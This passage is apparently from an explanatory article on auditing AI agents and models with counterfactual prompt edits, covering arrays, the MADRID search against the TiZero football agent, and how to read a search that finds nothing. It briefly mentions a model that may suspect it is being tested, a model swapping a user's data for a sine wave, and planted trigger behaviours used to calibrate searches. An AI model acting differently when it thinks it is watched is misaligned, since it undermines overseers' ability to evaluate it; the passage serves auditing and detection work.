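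The investigator's 30% threshold also excludes rare behaviours. If a model does something harmful in 1% of responses, a batch of 30 has a 26% chance of containing an example, and a 95% chance requires about 300 responses. A behaviour that passes the threshold can still be lost later. If it occurs in 30% of responses, removing its cause can lower its rate by at most 30 percentage points, short of the 50 needed to count as an effect.

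Finally, some causes cannot be removed by a clean edit, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it. A tester can delete the phrases that sound like a test, but the model may become suspicious for another reason. Rewriting the prompt thoroughly enough to prevent that would also change it in many other ways.

Pairs also can't trace a habit to its source in training. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It plotted sine waves for other MATLAB prompts too, but never for R or JavaScript. Changing the language shows where the habit applies, but no edit to the prompt can remove the training examples that presumably created it.

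### Covering arrays

Software testers use covering arrays to choose a small number of tests that still include every small combination of feature values. A covering array is a table in which each row is a test and each column is a feature. In an array of strength t, any t columns contain every possible combination of their values at least once. This array of strength 2 covers four features of the corridor in five tests, while testing every state would take 16.

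| Test | Coin on the right | Wall on the right | Lamp lit | Floor bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

For any two columns, such as the coin and the lamp, the rows include yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no.

The savings grow quickly with the number of features. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives an exact formula for strength 2. The smallest array for k yes-or-no features has n rows, where n is the lowest whole number for which the binomial coefficient C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) is at least k. For 20 features, n = 7 gives 15, which is too few, and n = 8 gives 35, so eight tests are enough.

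No such formula is known for most higher strengths, but small arrays have been found. Kuhn and colleagues describe a control panel with 34 switches and 17 billion possible settings. They cover every combination of settings for any three switches in 33 tests, and for any four in 85. Deleting 14 of the array's columns leaves a valid array for 20 features, so the engineer's agent needs at most 33 tests for combinations of three features and 85 for combinations of four.

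In general, the number of tests needed at strength t grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n features with v values each. It therefore grows much faster with the strength or the number of values per feature than with the number of features. For a phone with nine settings of three to five values each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 137 tests at strength 3 and 9,168 at strength 6.

A covering array on its own doesn't provide minimal pairs. No two rows of the corridor array differ in only one feature. To get pairs, the engineer can use each row as a starting state and change each feature in turn. With 33 rows and 20 features, that makes 660 pairs from at most 693 states. At 30 one-second runs per state, testing them takes just under six hours instead of a year.

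These pairs test each feature against every combination of any three others. If an edit's effect depends on no more than three other features, and the agent's behaviour isn't random, at least one pair must reveal it. Choosing 33 starting states at random would leave about 111 of the 9,120 three-feature combinations untested on average. Either set could still miss a behaviour that is triggered only by a combination of ten features.

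Whether three or four features are enough is an empirical question. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a NASA database, a single value caused 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values caused 93%, and combinations of up to three caused 98%. No failure in any of the systems they examined needed more than six values. However, people wrote those programs, largely as chains of explicit conditions. A neural network can add up small contributions from thousands of inputs, so its triggers may not be as simple.

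Testers can also measure the coverage of pairs they already have. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, scores any set of tests by the share of t-feature combinations it contains, even if the set wasn't designed for coverage. One starting state and its 20 single edits contain a fraction (t + 1)/2ᵗ of these combinations, the same formula as before. That is 75% of the two-feature combinations, 50% of the three-feature ones and about 1% of the ten-feature ones. Adding other kinds of edits around the same state raises coverage less than moving to a very different state.

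The score depends on the list of features. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that continuous features must first be divided into a few values. If an engineer records brightness only as "dark" or "bright", a set of pairs with full coverage could still miss an agent's reaction to one narrow band of brightness. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) reduces this problem by using a covering array for features with few values and a search for continuous ones.

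### Rewarding variety as well as success

A search rewarded only for finding failures may return hundreds of versions of the same failure. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that also looks for variety. They used it to test TiZero, a system that controls a simulated football team and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

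A starting position specifies where the ball and 20 players are. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's location, and keeps the worst position for TiZero that it has found in each cell. "Worst" is relative to another player, called a reference policy. There were 51 of these: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. The measure is

regret = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T),

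where π_T is TiZero and π_R is the reference policy. V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. Regret is high when the reference policy does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself from the same position.

At each step, MADRID picks a stored position, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and plays the new position four times with each team. The new position replaces the one stored in the same cell if its average regret is higher.

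On random positions, average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero looked stronger than the reference policies. On the positions that MADRID found, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, within 128 steps of play (a full match has 3,000). A version of MADRID that kept the archive but always tried new random positions did nearly as well early on, then fell behind the full version, which makes small changes to positions where TiZero had already done badly.

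The scores in the archive are probably somewhat inflated, because it keeps the highest ones. But videos of the games showed TiZero making 11 recognisable kinds of mistake, such as passing to players who were clearly offside, shooting into its own goal and failing to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. One run of 5,000 steps took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor and ten ordinary processors.

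MADRID compares two policies in the same state, so its results show where TiZero plays badly but not what it is responding to. A counterfactual pair would show how one policy's behaviour changes between two states. Samvelyan and colleagues take TiZero's passes to offside players as a sign that it doesn't understand the offside rule well. To test that, they could move the receiving player back until he is just onside and replay the position. If TiZero passes to him equally often in both positions, his being offside isn't affecting the pass.

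The same kind of archive could store pairs directly. Each cell would hold the smallest edit that flips the agent's action for one combination of edited feature and type of situation. The search would then continue after its first flip to fill the other cells. Variety would still be limited to what the cells record, as in MADRID, which searches for variety in the ball's location but not in, say, the players' formation.

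### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) widens coverage by changing where the agent starts. A trained agent plays until a random moment, when a second policy takes over and explores. After a fixed number of steps, the original agent resumes control, and people watch what it does. Because the exploring policy uses only legal moves, every state it reaches is possible in the game.

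The experiment used a simple grid of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten videos, then tried to pick the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three options.

| Videos shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 4% | 63% |
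| Moments when the agent was most certain | 15% | 64% |
| Play after exploration | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give 33% on the first task, so the exploration videos mostly stopped people from being misled. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, and one of the wrong options showed an agent that always succeeded. On the second task, which used other agents, the differences were not statistically significant. The groups were also small, with ten people each for the first task and about 20 for the second.

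The comparison favoured the new method, because neither of the other sets of videos ever showed the unfamiliar room. The method also had a perfect explorer, a program the researchers wrote that picked any reachable square and walked to it. This would be much harder in a complex game. Like RACCER, the explorer can't move a coin that the game never moves. The method is useful for finding new starting states, which a search can then edit slightly.

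### When a search finds nothing

If an engineer moves the coin in 300 random states and the agent never changes its action, the engineer can be 95% confident that the edit changes the action in fewer than 1% of states drawn in the same way. But if the coin is one part of a ten-feature trigger, moving it matters only when the other nine features are present, which happens in one state in 512. A test of 300 states would then miss the effect 56% of the time.

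A search might also fail because other features were enough to produce the behaviour on their own, because the behaviour rate shifted too little for 30 runs to detect, or because the algorithm stopped before reaching the right edit. Finding no flip therefore doesn't show that the agent ignores the feature.

To learn how much evidence a failed search provides, the engineer can measure how often the search finds a trigger that exists. They could train copies of the agent to respond to known triggers and run the same search on each copy. Suppose they initially think the original agent is equally likely to use the coin or ignore it. If the search finds 60% of the planted triggers, a failed search on the original agent lowers the probability that it uses the coin from 50% to 29%. If the search finds 95%, the probability falls to 5%.

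This works only if planted triggers are as hard to find as natural ones, and they may be easier. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the tools which failed to help in their study had clearly helped uncover quirks that other researchers had trained into models. A planted quirk often appears in a model's activations as something absent from the prompt, while a natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

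In a small domain, the engineer can be certain instead of estimating, because a program can run the agent in every state. Taxi has 500 states, and the 20-feature example has 1,048,576, which form 524,288 pairs for each feature. If the agent always acts the same way in a given state, and its action never changes within any of a feature's pairs, then the agent ignores that feature everywhere in the set. Overdetermination can't cause a feature to be missed, because the set also includes the states where the other cause is absent. If the agent acts partly at random, the engineer would need to compare the policy's exact probabilities, since repeated runs could miss a small shift.

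Formal verification can sometimes give the same guarantee without running every state separately. Kuhn and colleagues describe model checkers, programs that explore a mathematical model of a system to determine whether a stated property is true. The engineer could state that moving the coin never changes the agent's action. If that is false, the checker returns a counterexample, which here would be a counterfactual pair. If it is true, the checker proves it, but only for the states and features in the model. An agent proved to ignore the coin in corridors with a grey floor might still follow it where the floor is red.
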